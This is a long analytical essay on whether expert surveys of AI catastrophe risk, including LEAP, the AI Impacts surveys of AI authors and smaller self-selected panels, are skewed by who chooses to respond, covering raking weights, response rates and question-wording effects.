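Policy researchers accepted about three times as often as industry staff. This alone would raise the EA share, because EA ties are presumably more common in think tanks than in economics departments or companies. In an invented example, 40% of policy invitees and about 7% of the others have EA ties, or 14% overall. Policy researchers were 22% of the full list but 34% of the 280 participants from it, so the EA share would rise to about 18% even if EA ties had no effect on acceptance within each field. In this example, about four of the fourteen extra points would come from think-tank researchers answering surveys about AI more readily than engineers do, perhaps because the subject is closer to their work.

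Age may matter in a similar way. Respondents averaged 37 years old with 12 years of experience, compared with 40 and 14 for people on the institute's lists. People with EA ties are probably younger than other experts, since the movement began around 2010, so some of their apparent eagerness to accept invitations may be due to their age.

EA ties may also have been measured differently among respondents than among everyone else. Experts' descriptions of themselves count towards EA affiliation, and the organisers can ask people who enrol how they see themselves. For the thousands who never replied, they would have to rely on public evidence such as grants, statements and job descriptions. If they used answers from enrolment, they would have found ties among respondents that they would have missed among everyone else. If this accounted for five of the 28 percentage points, the like-for-like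 comparison would be 23% against 14%, and the ratio about 1.8.

Several of these effects could occur together. The invented policy example and the invented measurement error together lower the ratio to about 1.4, while a lower EA share among the later industry invitees would raise it again. The direction of the difference seems fairly certain, but its size doesn't. A better calculation would include only people on the first lists, apply the same evidence of EA ties to those who answered and those who didn't, and compare their acceptance rates within each field. The institute should have the records to do this.

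None of this shows why people with EA ties accept. They may worry about AI, but they may also recognise the institute's name, think well of its funder, or enjoy forecasting, which is a popular pastime in the movement. Whatever the reason, the panel's composition changes, which matters to anyone interpreting its median.

### A survey from a campaigning organisation

Sponsorship may matter in other surveys too. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked experts how well 27 safety measures would reduce four kinds of large-scale harm, including biological weapons and damage to democracy. They invited 303 people and 76 answered (about 25%). Of the respondents, 40.8% worked in academia, 39.5% in non-profit organisations and 7.9% in industry.

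Uuk, the lead author, worked at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and a co-author worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Experts who consider such organisations alarmist have a reason to ignore the invitation. But Uuk and colleagues chose experts for their publications, leadership roles and participation in major AI conferences, and included specialists in discrimination and critical infrastructure, who need not have any connection with effective altruism. The researchers acknowledge possible response bias and underrepresentation of industry.

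Respondents weren't asked to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, so a sample tilted toward worried experts might instead produce higher ratings for strict measures. Between 62% and 87% of respondents, depending on the type of harm, agreed that outside audits before a model's release would be effective. Only six respondents were from industry, too few to show whether company staff in general would have agreed.

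### How raking corrects the panel

LEAP's organisers adjusted for the EA imbalance by raking, the usual weighting method in opinion polling, so that the panel matched their first lists.

The simplest form of reweighting would group people by every combination of traits and compare each group's share with its share of the target population. LEAP uses eight traits: experience, age, EA affiliation, gender, continent, education, employment at a leading AI lab, and field. With the institute's categories, these make 6,144 combinations for 339 people, so nearly all the groups would be empty. Raking needs only the total for each trait. It adjusts the weights to match one trait at a time and repeats the process until all of them fit.

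The table uses an invented panel of 100 people, of whom 28 have EA ties and 34 work in policy. The targets are 14% and 25%, respectively.

| Group | People | Total weight after matching EA ties | Total weight after matching policy | Final weight per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA ties, policy | 18 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 0.47 |
| EA ties, other fields | 10 | 5.0 | 5.2 | 0.56 |
| No EA ties, policy | 16 | 19.1 | 17.0 | 1.04 |
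| No EA ties, other fields | 56 | 66.9 | 69.8 | 1.24 |

First, everyone with EA ties gets a weight of 14/28, or 0.5, and everyone else gets 86/72, or about 1.19. The EA share is now right, but policy people make up 28.1% of the total weight instead of 25%. The next step lowers the weights of policy people and raises everyone else's, which corrects the policy share but drops the EA share to 13.2%. Each further round shifts the shares less, and after a few rounds both are very close to their targets. A policy researcher with EA ties ends up with a weight just under 0.5, and someone with neither trait ends up with about 1.25.

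The weighted median is the answer at which the weights, added from the lowest answer to the highest, reach half the total. If experts with EA ties gave higher answers than the others, the median falls.

In LEAP's first survey, raking reduced the EA share of respondents from 28% to 12%, slightly under the 14% on the institute's lists. It also raised the average age from 37 to 40. The weighted results include later invitees and recommended experts, but the institute doesn't use them to set the targets. This limits how much lopsided referrals can skew the results, because raking gives people with EA ties less weight when they are overrepresented, however they were recruited.

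The traits LEAP chose suit the problem better than the usual ones. EA affiliation is at least a rough indicator of opinion about AI risk, and the institute had this information even for people who never replied.

Raking is still a rough correction, however, because it uses the respondents without EA ties to represent all the invitees without them, who made up 86% of the first lists. If worried experts in this group respond twice as often as unworried ones, the weights don't correct for it, and the error affects the part of the panel with the most weight. Raking can't correct the lists either. If they contained too many risk-focused think tanks, raking would reproduce the excess.

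### Did the weights change the forecasts?

Murphy and colleagues report no meaningful change in the aggregate results when they reduced the weight of the EA group. To support this, they compared the weighted and unweighted medians for the questions in the first three surveys. For each question, they divided the difference between the two medians by the standard deviation of the unweighted answers, a measure of their spread. This puts questions about dollars, percentages and jobs on one scale.

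For experts, the typical difference was zero in all three surveys. The middle half of the differences lay between −0.07 and 0.01 standard deviations in the first survey, at zero in the second, and between −0.09 and 0 in the third. The largest difference was −0.38 standard deviations, in the second survey.

The median expert predicted, for example, that generative AI would assist 18% of American working hours in 2030. Experts' central forecasts on this question had a standard deviation of roughly 15 percentage points, judging from the variation Murphy and colleagues report. A change of 0.09 standard deviations would move the median by about 1.4 points, which hardly matters.

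However, this comparison is between the panel with all eight adjustments and the panel with none, so it doesn't isolate the effect of EA ties. The total change may be small because reducing the EA share lowered some forecasts while another adjustment raised them. The most obvious candidate is the doubled weight given to staff at leading labs, who had rarely accepted invitations. Raking on EA affiliation alone would show whether the adjustments offset each other.

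The median can also hide differences because experts tend to give round numbers. If a large block of them answer 20%, the median can stay at 20% even when the weights on either side shift considerably. A change of exactly zero is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that the groups agree.

### The questions the test covered

The first three surveys had no questions about catastrophe. The first covered scores on a mathematics benchmark, self-driving taxis, employment, the general speed of AI progress, AI's eventual importance compared with past technologies, and the main weaknesses of current systems. The second covered AI in science, including drug discovery, as well as electricity use and whether AI would help solve a famous open problem in mathematics. The third covered investment, the use of AI at work, AI companions, open and closed models, and obstacles to adoption.

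The question about AI's importance comes closest to measuring worry about catastrophe. The top level of its scale is an event that alters the fate of the planet, such as the rise of humans. But the question measured the size of AI's impact, not whether the impact would be good, so an expert who expects AI to cure most diseases and one who expects it to kill everyone could both choose the top level.

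The institute's reassurance covers forecasts of AI progress, adoption and broad impact, and there is good reason not to extend it to catastrophe. In the institute's 2024 adversarial collaboration, sceptics and concerned participants gave almost the same chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, but their estimates of existential catastrophe differed 250-fold. Reweighting a panel made of those two groups would barely have changed its forecast of AI's abilities but could have greatly changed its forecast of catastrophe. Experts with and without EA ties may differ in the same way.

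Measuring the change in standard deviations would also cause trouble here, because answers about catastrophe tend to include many close to zero and a few at 50% or higher, and the high ones inflate the standard deviation. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 percentage points and reweighting cuts the median from 5% to 2.5%. The published risk has halved, but the standardised change is only 0.125, which would look small alongside the changes in the first three surveys. For catastrophe, a reader would need to see the two medians or their ratio.

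### The catastrophe forecasts of 2026

LEAP first asked about AI catastrophe in its ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The survey used nearly the same threshold as the tournament, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and AI had to be the direct cause. Experts gave separate answers for two scenarios of AI progress up to 2030, a slow one in which AI is a capable assistant and a rapid one in which it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

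| Median expert's chance of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%.

These forecasts depend on a scenario, so they can't be compared directly with the tournament's 12% for AI experts and 2% for superforecasters, but a rough conversion is possible. In LEAP's first survey, the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for a moderate scenario. If the risk by 2100 in the moderate scenario is between 2% and 10%, the overall forecast is about 4% to 8%. This calculation mixes averages with medians and combines surveys about a year apart, so it only loosely supports placing LEAP's experts between the tournament's two groups. It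 also can't show the effect of having fewer members with EA ties, because LEAP's experts include many economists, while the tournament's 12% came from AI experts alone.

For the first three surveys, Murphy and colleagues reported weighted medians by default. If the institute still does, the 2026 medians already adjust for the surplus of experts with EA ties. But its summary of the ninth survey doesn't compare weighted and unweighted medians, so it doesn't show how much any weighting changed the 10% figure.

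The panel may also have changed in the meantime. The number of experts completing a survey fell by 23% between the first and the second, and by 4% between the second and the third. In the second drop, the policy group lost the most (7.2%) and the economists the least (1.7%), which would slightly reduce the EA share if policy researchers have EA ties more often. Five more surveys came before the one on catastrophe, and people who find the subject absurd may have skipped that one in particular.

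The institute could settle much of this by publishing the ninth survey's medians separately for experts with and without EA ties. The tournament had too few AI experts for this comparison, but even after dropouts, LEAP should have several dozen experts with EA ties and more without them.

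## Do worried researchers answer the large surveys of AI authors more often?

LEAP's organisers could look up the EA ties of people who ignored their invitation, but organisers who write to thousands of researchers generally know nothing about the opinions of those who don't reply. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom made an early attempt to find out in their 2012–2013 survey. They wrote again to 28 people who had not answered, and three replied. One invited speaker refused to answer what he called a "biased questionnaire", as you might expect from a sceptic who thinks the question is ill-posed.

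Three replies are too few to show much. If three quarters of the non-respondents would have given later dates for human-level machine intelligence than the typical respondent, the chance that all three replies would be late is still only 42% (0.75³). More often than not, Müller and Bostrom would have seen a mixture and noticed nothing unusual. The three who replied may also differ from the other 25, who did not answer even the second request.

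Müller and Bostrom compared the dates that people gave for machine intelligence, not their estimates of risk. People can agree about dates and disagree about risk, as the two camps in the 2024 adversarial collaboration did. Forecasts of dates can also change while estimates of risk stay the same. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that AI researchers' forecast for machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 5% both times.

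### The four AI Impacts surveys

Those figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace has led at AI Impacts since 2016. She and her colleagues write to people who published at leading AI venues in a recent year, and they have kept most questions almost identical. In 2016 and 2022 they contacted researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, and wrote to every author whose email address they could find. This rule prevents the organisers from picking their acquaintances, which was the main weakness of recruitment for the 2022 tournament.

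AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the number of respondents for each year. The table also shows the response rate and the median answers to two questions. The first was about the chance that the long-run effect of human-level machine intelligence would be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second, added in 2022, was about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

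| Survey | Respondents | Uptake | Median, extremely bad outcome | Median, extinction or severe disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | – | 10% |

The 2024 figures come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

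Uptake halved over eight years, and in the last survey the median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment doubled. This would be expected if less worried researchers were gradually losing interest in the survey, but the doubling exaggerates how much the answers changed. The mean answer to the same question rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median stays at 5% until half the respondents give a higher figure, and then it can jump to 10%. In 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with between 41% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording, so the share rose by at most ten percentage points.

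Researchers may also have become more worried. Their forecast for machines outperforming humans at every task moved five years earlier, to 2042, and many new systems came out in 2024. Selective participation doesn't explain the earlier surveys particularly well, because the response rate fell from 21% to 15% between 2016 and 2023 while the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes stayed the same. Comparing the answers of people who took part in both 2023 and 2024 would help to separate a change of opinion from a change in who replies.

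### What people know when they decide whether to reply

Interest in the topic is one of the main reasons people answer surveys, so Grace and her colleagues try to hide the part of the topic that might divide researchers. Their 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. They wrote to each author individually instead of asking people to pass the survey on, and they sent an announcement beforehand and at least four reminders.

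The organisers also paid participants. In October 2023 they ran a trial with about 2,000 people, offering half of them $50 and the other half nothing. The half offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers extended the offer to everyone. The median participant needed about 16 minutes, so the payment came to nearly $190 an hour. That gives people who don't care about the topic a reason to respond, and a survey about AI's future would otherwise miss them.

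The invitation still gave clues about the survey's content, since it included some of the organisers' names and affiliations and links to earlier surveys. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that recipients were increasingly likely to know the survey already, because the earlier ones had received a lot of publicity and many researchers had taken them. A researcher who remembered headlines about a 5% chance of extinction would have expected questions on that subject.

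In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a long defence of the surveys' methods, Grace gives several reasons to doubt that recognition matters much. In 2016, when hardly anyone had heard of AI Impacts, the median probability given to extremely bad outcomes was already 5%. In 2023, most of the invited authors came from venues that the earlier surveys hadn't covered, and their answers were similar to everyone else's. In the written comments of 2024, only four people mentioned her by name, and two of them said they were familiar with her. The comparison with 2016 is the most persuasive, since the question was the same and AI Impacts was much less well known then. The comments are weaker evidence, because people who recognised her and disliked the project would mostly not have taken the survey.

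She also tested different logos and affiliations in 2022. Some invitations named Oxford University or its Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Others named AI Impacts or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has warned for many years that AI could cause human extinction. Some had no logo. Every combination of logos drew a response rate of 8% or 9% before reminders raised the final rate to about 17%. Response rates varied more by affiliation, but in no sensible order. The rate was especially high for Oxford alone and especially low for Oxford together with its institute.

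AI Impacts admits that this was not a careful experiment. Grace was trying to raise the response rate, so she sent out small batches, changed other parts of the invitation at the same time and concentrated on the versions that seemed promising. She thinks she would have noticed if the safety organisations' logos had strongly encouraged people to take part. She is probably right, but a logo can change who replies without changing how many do. If the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's logo attracted ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptics, the answers would change but the response rate would not. Comparing the risk estimates from people who saw each logo would test this directly, though the small batches would make the comparison imprecise.

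A neutral invitation also doesn't produce a random sample. Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, recruited NeurIPS and ICML authors for paid interviews with a message that didn't mention AI safety. Usually fewer than 5% responded. Gates thought the sample leaned towards friendly, sociable people who had time and wanted to talk about their work, help out or earn the money. There is no obvious reason for sociable researchers to worry more about extinction than others, so this skew may be fairly harmless, but nobody has measured it.

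### Who left after seeing the questions

Very few people quit the 2023 survey partway through, so few can have given up because they disliked its questions about extinction. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. Even for the most frequently skipped question, about when machines would be able to replace AI researchers, 90% of those who saw it gave an answer. Many questions have far fewer than 2,778 answers because the organisers gave each one to a random subset of participants to keep the survey short.

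AI Impacts calculates how far the missing answers could have shifted the median. If the 5% who didn't finish were the least worried people, and the next least worried 5% skipped the extinction question, the true median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile. That answer is 5%, the same as the reported median. The figures for 2024 look similar, with 1,489 people, or 94% of those whose answers AI Impacts analysed, answering a version of the extinction question.

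Grace also concludes that few people declined the invitation because they expected questions about extinction. If many had, one would expect many others to quit when they reached those questions, and they didn't. This argument has some merit, but quitting a survey is a different decision from declining an invitation. Someone who has spent ten minutes on a survey and will receive $50 for finishing it has a good reason to put up with an annoying question, whereas ignoring an email takes no effort.

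The completion figures also leave out people who answered nothing, about 15% of those who looked at the questions. These people could see at most three pages before the survey required an answer, and extinction came up only on the third. The compulsory question was apparently the one about the long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence, where participants had to divide 100% among five outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. A sceptic who thinks such probabilities are meaningless had to make some up or leave. Anyone who left at that point without having answered earlier questions is counted as never having taken part.

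There were few such people, however. If the 2,778 respondents were 85% of those who looked, about 490 people looked and left. The organisers had 18,459 working addresses, so around 15,000 people never saw the questions and must have decided not to respond based on the emails, or without reading them. This is good evidence that questions about extinction didn't put off most non-respondents, but it doesn't show that the 15,000 had the same opinions as the people who replied.

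### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 people who had responded to the 2023 survey and 589 who hadn't. They compared the two samples by gender, region, citations, the year each person began a PhD, and whether they worked in industry or academia. Several groups were less likely to respond than the average invitee.

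| Group | Likelihood of responding, relative to the average | What the group's answers were like |
|---|---|---|
| Industry staff | 61% | Median of 5% for extinction or severe disempowerment, same as academics |
| Women | 66% | Less extreme expectations, both good and bad |
| People with at least 1,000 citations | 69% | No significant difference in when they expected human-level AI |
| People in Asia | 84% | Median of 10% for extinction or severe disempowerment among those with a first degree from Asia |

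Response rates differed considerably between groups. Only about 9% of industry staff responded, compared with an average of 15%. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) write in the abstract of the journal version that most groups responded at similar rates, which is a generous summary of the figures in the 2024 version.

But a group's low response rate biases the result only if its answers differ from everyone else's, and mostly they didn't. Industry staff had the same median as academics, so giving them more weight wouldn't change the overall median. Women were only about a tenth of both samples, so their low response rate can't have changed the result much. The clearest bias is the opposite of the one critics suspect, because people in Asia responded less often and researchers educated there gave higher estimates of the risk. Correcting for that would raise the overall figure, if it changed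 it at all.

The Asian result also counts against the theory that people who recognised AI Impacts drove up the estimates. AI Impacts is based in Berkeley, so it is probably better known in the United States than in Asia, yet the median estimate among North Americans was 5%.

Grace and colleagues couldn't look up anyone's opinions, so their comparison can miss differences in opinion, just as raking on job titles and age can. It also leaves out people who were never on the list. Portfolio reports that, according to the organisers, researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 survey because those companies now publish less at the venues the names were taken from. The industry staff who still publish there may have different views from their colleagues who don't.

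### Researchers who had hardly thought about it

AI Impacts' best argument is based on the respondents' own interest in the subject. In 2023 the organisers asked participants how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The five possible answers ranged from "very little" (for example, someone who couldn't remember thinking about it) to "a great deal" (someone with a particular interest).

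Only 10.3% chose "a great deal". AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents who belong to the AI safety community, since people who work on catastrophic risk would almost certainly describe it as a particular interest. Grace thinks it likely that community members respond more often than others. Some have written to her to check that colleagues had been invited. But if all 10.3% had given answers above the median, removing them would move the median to about the 45th percentile of the original answers, which is 5%.

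Among respondents who had given the matter little or very little thought, the median chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was also 5%. These people are unlikely to have answered a 16-minute survey because of strong feelings about a subject they had barely considered. They probably didn't know AI Impacts either, so they couldn't have guessed what the questions would be. The headline figure therefore doesn't depend on people who answered in order to express alarm.

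The median answer among people who had thought a lot or a great deal about the question was 9%. Grace and colleagues point out that more thought may lead to better predictions, or that people may think a lot about AI because they were worried to begin with.

A different table in their 2024 paper shows a much bigger gap, but it conflicts with other figures in the paper. In that table, 71% of those who had thought a lot or a great deal put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The median among people who had thought a lot would then have to be above 10%, but the next table gives it as 5%. The 71% is also hard to reconcile with the 38% of all respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 10% or more. The medians fit the rest of the paper better. The anonymised answers are public, so anyone could recalculate the table.

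If the medians are correct, the argument rules out the possibility that eager pessimists produce the result. It does much less to address the absence of sceptics, because a convinced sceptic would not be among the people who had thought little about the subject. The speaker who turned down Müller and Bostrom presumably had firm views, and in AI Impacts' survey he would have belonged with those who had thought a lot. So would other researchers who know the arguments for catastrophe and reject them.

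The check could miss a tilt. Suppose that, of a field's 1,000 researchers, 700 have hardly thought about AI catastrophe, 100 have thought about it and are worried, and 200 have thought about it and dismiss it. If 15% of the first group, 30% of the second and 5% of the third reply, the survey gets 105, 30 and 10 answers. Three quarters of the respondents who have thought about the question are worried, compared with a third of such researchers in the field. The median among respondents who have hardly thought about it is exactly right, so the check would not detect the tilt.

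The example also supports Grace's position. The overall median in such a survey would be too high, but not by much, because people with no fixed opinion would still give most of the answers. Selection would distort the result badly only if a great many researchers were dismissive, or if the people who had hardly thought about the question were themselves a biased group.

The second possibility is more troubling. Some researchers may never have thought about superhuman machines because the idea seems silly to them. They might skip an email about "the future of AI progress", while others who have ignored the subject but find it intriguing open it. The survey would then use the second group's answers to represent both. The $50 and the vague invitation should narrow this difference. Still, among researchers who had thought little about the subject, the survey has answers only from those willing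 to spend a quarter of an hour on AI's future, and it has no information on the rest.

### The critics and their evidence

The most common complaint about these surveys is their low response rate. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a summary of the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, was sceptical of any survey with a 15% response rate. The reader argued that many AI researchers don't seem very concerned about AI's risks, so they may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently if they had. Asked where this impression came from, the reader cited conversations with two computer science professors. The professors may well be right that their colleagues are unconcerned, but two people are a far weaker sample of the field than 2,778 authors.

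AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is normal. It cites an analysis by Hamilton, who found a median of 26% in 199 surveys and lower rates for surveys with long invitation lists. For lists of more than 20,000 people, one would expect about 10%. The response rate was 15.7% in a survey of life scientists and 4% in the University College London survey of AI researchers, whose respondents seldom named existential risk as their main concern. These comparisons answer the charge that Grace's team did a poor job, but they don't show that the results are unbiased, since a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased. The better reply is the general finding that response rates are a poor guide to the size of the bias.

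Other critics object to the sponsor. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* connects the 2023 survey with effective altruism, and reports the complaint that the movement's interest in speculative future dangers distracts from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. The survey does have this connection, because Open Philanthropy funded it. Open Philanthropy also funded LEAP and the 2024 adversarial collaboration.

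Grace answers that she has little reason to please funders, because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. Much of the money she raises for the survey goes to participants, to reduce bias, and she thinks it would be odd to spend $100,000 on that and then introduce bias on a funder's behalf. That is a fair answer to the suspicion that the organisers might slant the results, but it doesn't address whether a sponsor's reputation affects who replies. The evidence on that question comes from the trial of logos and the comparison with 2016.

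Some people decline because of what they think of such research. In 2024 the organisers added a link for people to quickly explain why they didn't want to take part, and twelve used it. Two of them said, among other reasons, that they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from the research. They mentioned campaigns to slow AI progress, and attention going to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". Both objections sound like they came from people who would have given low estimates.

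Grace infers from this poll that about 10% of non-respondents might stay away because of their opinions. She considers that unlikely, and says the effect on the results would be small even so. The poll can't support any particular figure, because with two out of twelve the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to almost half. The twelve people who explained themselves are also hardly typical of the thousands who didn't reply. Grace herself notes that others who said they had no time might have found it for a subject they took more seriously.

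Her claim that the effect would be small is also doubtful. About 15,700 people didn't answer the 2023 survey, and 10% of them would be 1,570 people, more than half as many as did answer. If those 1,570 had all given probabilities close to zero, the median would have fallen well below 5%. Grace's conclusion holds only if opinion-based refusals are much rarer than 10%, or if the people who refuse are not all sceptics. Both are reasonable assumptions, but twelve replies can't establish either.

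### How much depends on the wording

Critics also object to the extinction question itself, which the Scientific American article describes as loaded. The organisers asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which combines outcomes that people may judge quite differently. AI Impacts lists this among the survey's real weaknesses. Grace chose the broad wording because she was interested in anything that would effectively end humanity, but she accepts that nobody knows how much of the 5% is literal extinction, and that some evidence suggests it is only a small part. Reporting the result as "a 5% chance that AI kills everyone" therefore misquotes the survey.

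Small changes of wording also had a large effect. Participants who were asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause extinction or severe disempowerment gave a median of 5%, while those asked for the chance that human inability to control AI would cause it gave a median of 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could lead to that outcome, so it can't be the more likely of the two. The pattern was the same in 2022 and 2023. Any bias from selective participation would have to be larger than this wording effect to stand out.

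AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues found a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome. A similar but not identical question produced a median of 5% in 2016 and 2022. The difference could be due to the wording, the year or the people who replied, and it is impossible to tell which from the medians alone.

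The Forecasting Research Institute's experiment with question formats suggests that some people who write "5%" mean only "small but not zero". Grace replies that someone who believed in a tiny probability and felt obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 20% or more, and those answers can't all stand for a tiny probability. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject should be the least likely to make this mistake, and they gave higher estimates.

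These are good arguments about the survey as a whole, but they are weakest for the respondents who had hardly thought about the question. People with no prior opinion may simply pick a number that sounds like a small risk worth mentioning, such as 5%, rather than round a tiny probability they already had in mind. If so, their median agrees with everyone else's partly because people tend to write down the same small number. The agreement would still show that eager pessimists hadn't inflated the result, but it would be weaker evidence of what researchers who ignore the subject believe.

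### Paying more to reach fewer people

The surest way to learn what non-respondents think is to persuade more of them to respond. AI Impacts says it could still do this by offering some people much more than $50 and estimating what difference that makes. If the response rate in the better-paid group rose from 15% to 40% and the median stayed at 5%, it would be hard to argue that the survey had missed many sceptics. If the median fell to 2%, the critics would have been right about the direction of the bias and would have a rough idea of its size.

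The critic on the Effective Altruism Forum similarly proposed writing to a random sample of perhaps 4,000 authors and offering each something like $100. A sample of that size would be large enough, because the existing surveys have far more respondents than a stable median requires, and adding more does nothing to reduce non-response bias. It might not save money, though. At $50 each, the 2,778 respondents of 2023 were entitled to $138,900. Paying $100 to each respondent from a sample of 4,000 would cost less than that only if fewer than 35% replied.

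## Do panels recruited in other ways report less worry?

If recruiting through networks of worried people inflates estimates of AI risk, panels recruited in other ways should report lower ones. Many do, and some report estimates ten times lower. But their organisers also asked different questions at different times and wanted to hear from different people, so recruitment may explain only part of any gap.

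### Groups chosen for their concern

Some samples lean towards worry by design. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security surveyed its attendees. The Centre for Effective Altruism runs this small meeting for leaders in the field of existential risk. A month later, Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled the audience of a talk at Harvard. Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the talk about a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

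Two surveys from 2021 covered people who work on AI safety. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett ran one, and an employee of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ran the other, writing to staff there and at five other organisations, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Open Philanthropy.

| Group | Date | Outcome | Respondents | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and governance researchers (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett) | 2021 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 75 | 10% |
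| Staff at six organisations | 2021 | A drastically worse future because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended | 44 | 30% |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 59 | 25% |
| Harvard audience, before the talk | March 2026 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment caused by AI, if companies proceed largely unimpeded | 89 | 40–60% |

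Published AI researchers in AI Impacts' surveys gave a median chance of 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024 that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The lowest answer at the Summit was 5%, so the typical researcher surveyed in 2023 would have been among the least worried people there. But the Summit's question also covered dangers other than AI, and one attendee expected most of the risk to come from effects such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction itself below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The 25% therefore includes more than the risk of AI killing everyone.

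The Summit's attendees were not a cross-section of AI researchers, and its organisers warned that respondents had probably already concluded that these risks deserve dedicated attention. Some people in the field doubted that the Summit represented even AI safety. One critic estimated that the invited circle accounted for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and others listed groups with different outlooks, such as academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development. The critic who gave the 30% estimate also objected that attendees had received memos by leading figures to read before the poll. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading them.

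### Two surveys of safety staff, one year

The two surveys from 2021 produced very different results even though their organisers approached similar people. Both went to staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The survey by Carlier, Clarke and Schuett produced a median of 10%, and the other produced 30%. The wording should have made the first figure higher, because it included catastrophes caused by deliberate misuse of AI, while the second covered only systems that don't do what their users intended.

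Staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the employer of the second survey's organiser, can't account for most of the difference between the two surveys. They gave a median of 70% and made up 5 of the 27 people who named their employer in the second survey, compared with 1 of 43 in the other. But the remaining 22 still had a median of 26%. The other 17 respondents gave no affiliation and had a median of 35%, and some of them may also have worked at the institute.

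The way the surveys were run may also explain the difference. Carlier, Clarke and Schuett asked people to choose from a list of probabilities with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem more normal. The other organiser simply asked for a number. His survey was much shorter, so busier or less interested people may have been more willing to answer it. Some respondents would also have known that he considered the risk high, which may have changed their answers or made them keener to reply.

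Nobody has separated these effects. A threefold gap between two samples of the same small profession is a reason for caution when comparing panels that have much less in common.

### The Harvard audience

The median answer before the Harvard talk was about ten times the 5% that AI authors gave in 2023. The questions were nearly the same, but Kestin and Soares told people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which rules out one of the main ways a catastrophe might be prevented. They also had people choose from seven ranges instead of writing in an answer, and they asked more than two years later. They list all of these differences, along with self-selection, as likely causes of the gap.

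Another of their questions allows a cleaner comparison because several surveys have used the same statement, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Timing might explain some of the gap, and so might age, since only four of the 89 people in the audience sample were undergraduates. But self-selection is the most plausible reason for much of it, because a talk with that title would attract people who took the idea seriously.

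The Harvard results also bear on AI Impacts' best argument, that researchers who had hardly thought about superhuman AI gave the same median as everyone else. At Harvard, people who had read or heard little about the arguments also gave much the same estimates as people who knew them well, at least before the talk. But the Harvard audience was heavily self-selected, and the same thing may have attracted both groups, so agreement between such groups doesn't prove that a sample is neutral. AI Impacts is in a stronger position because its invitation didn't mention risk, whereas the title of the Harvard talk stated the conclusion. The Harvard comparison is also imprecise, because only 16 people said they knew little or nothing.

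After about an hour of talk, discussion and questions, the average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Nine of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. A panel's reading material can therefore matter as well as its recruitment, especially if many members are new to the subject.

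### Broad surveys by other organisers

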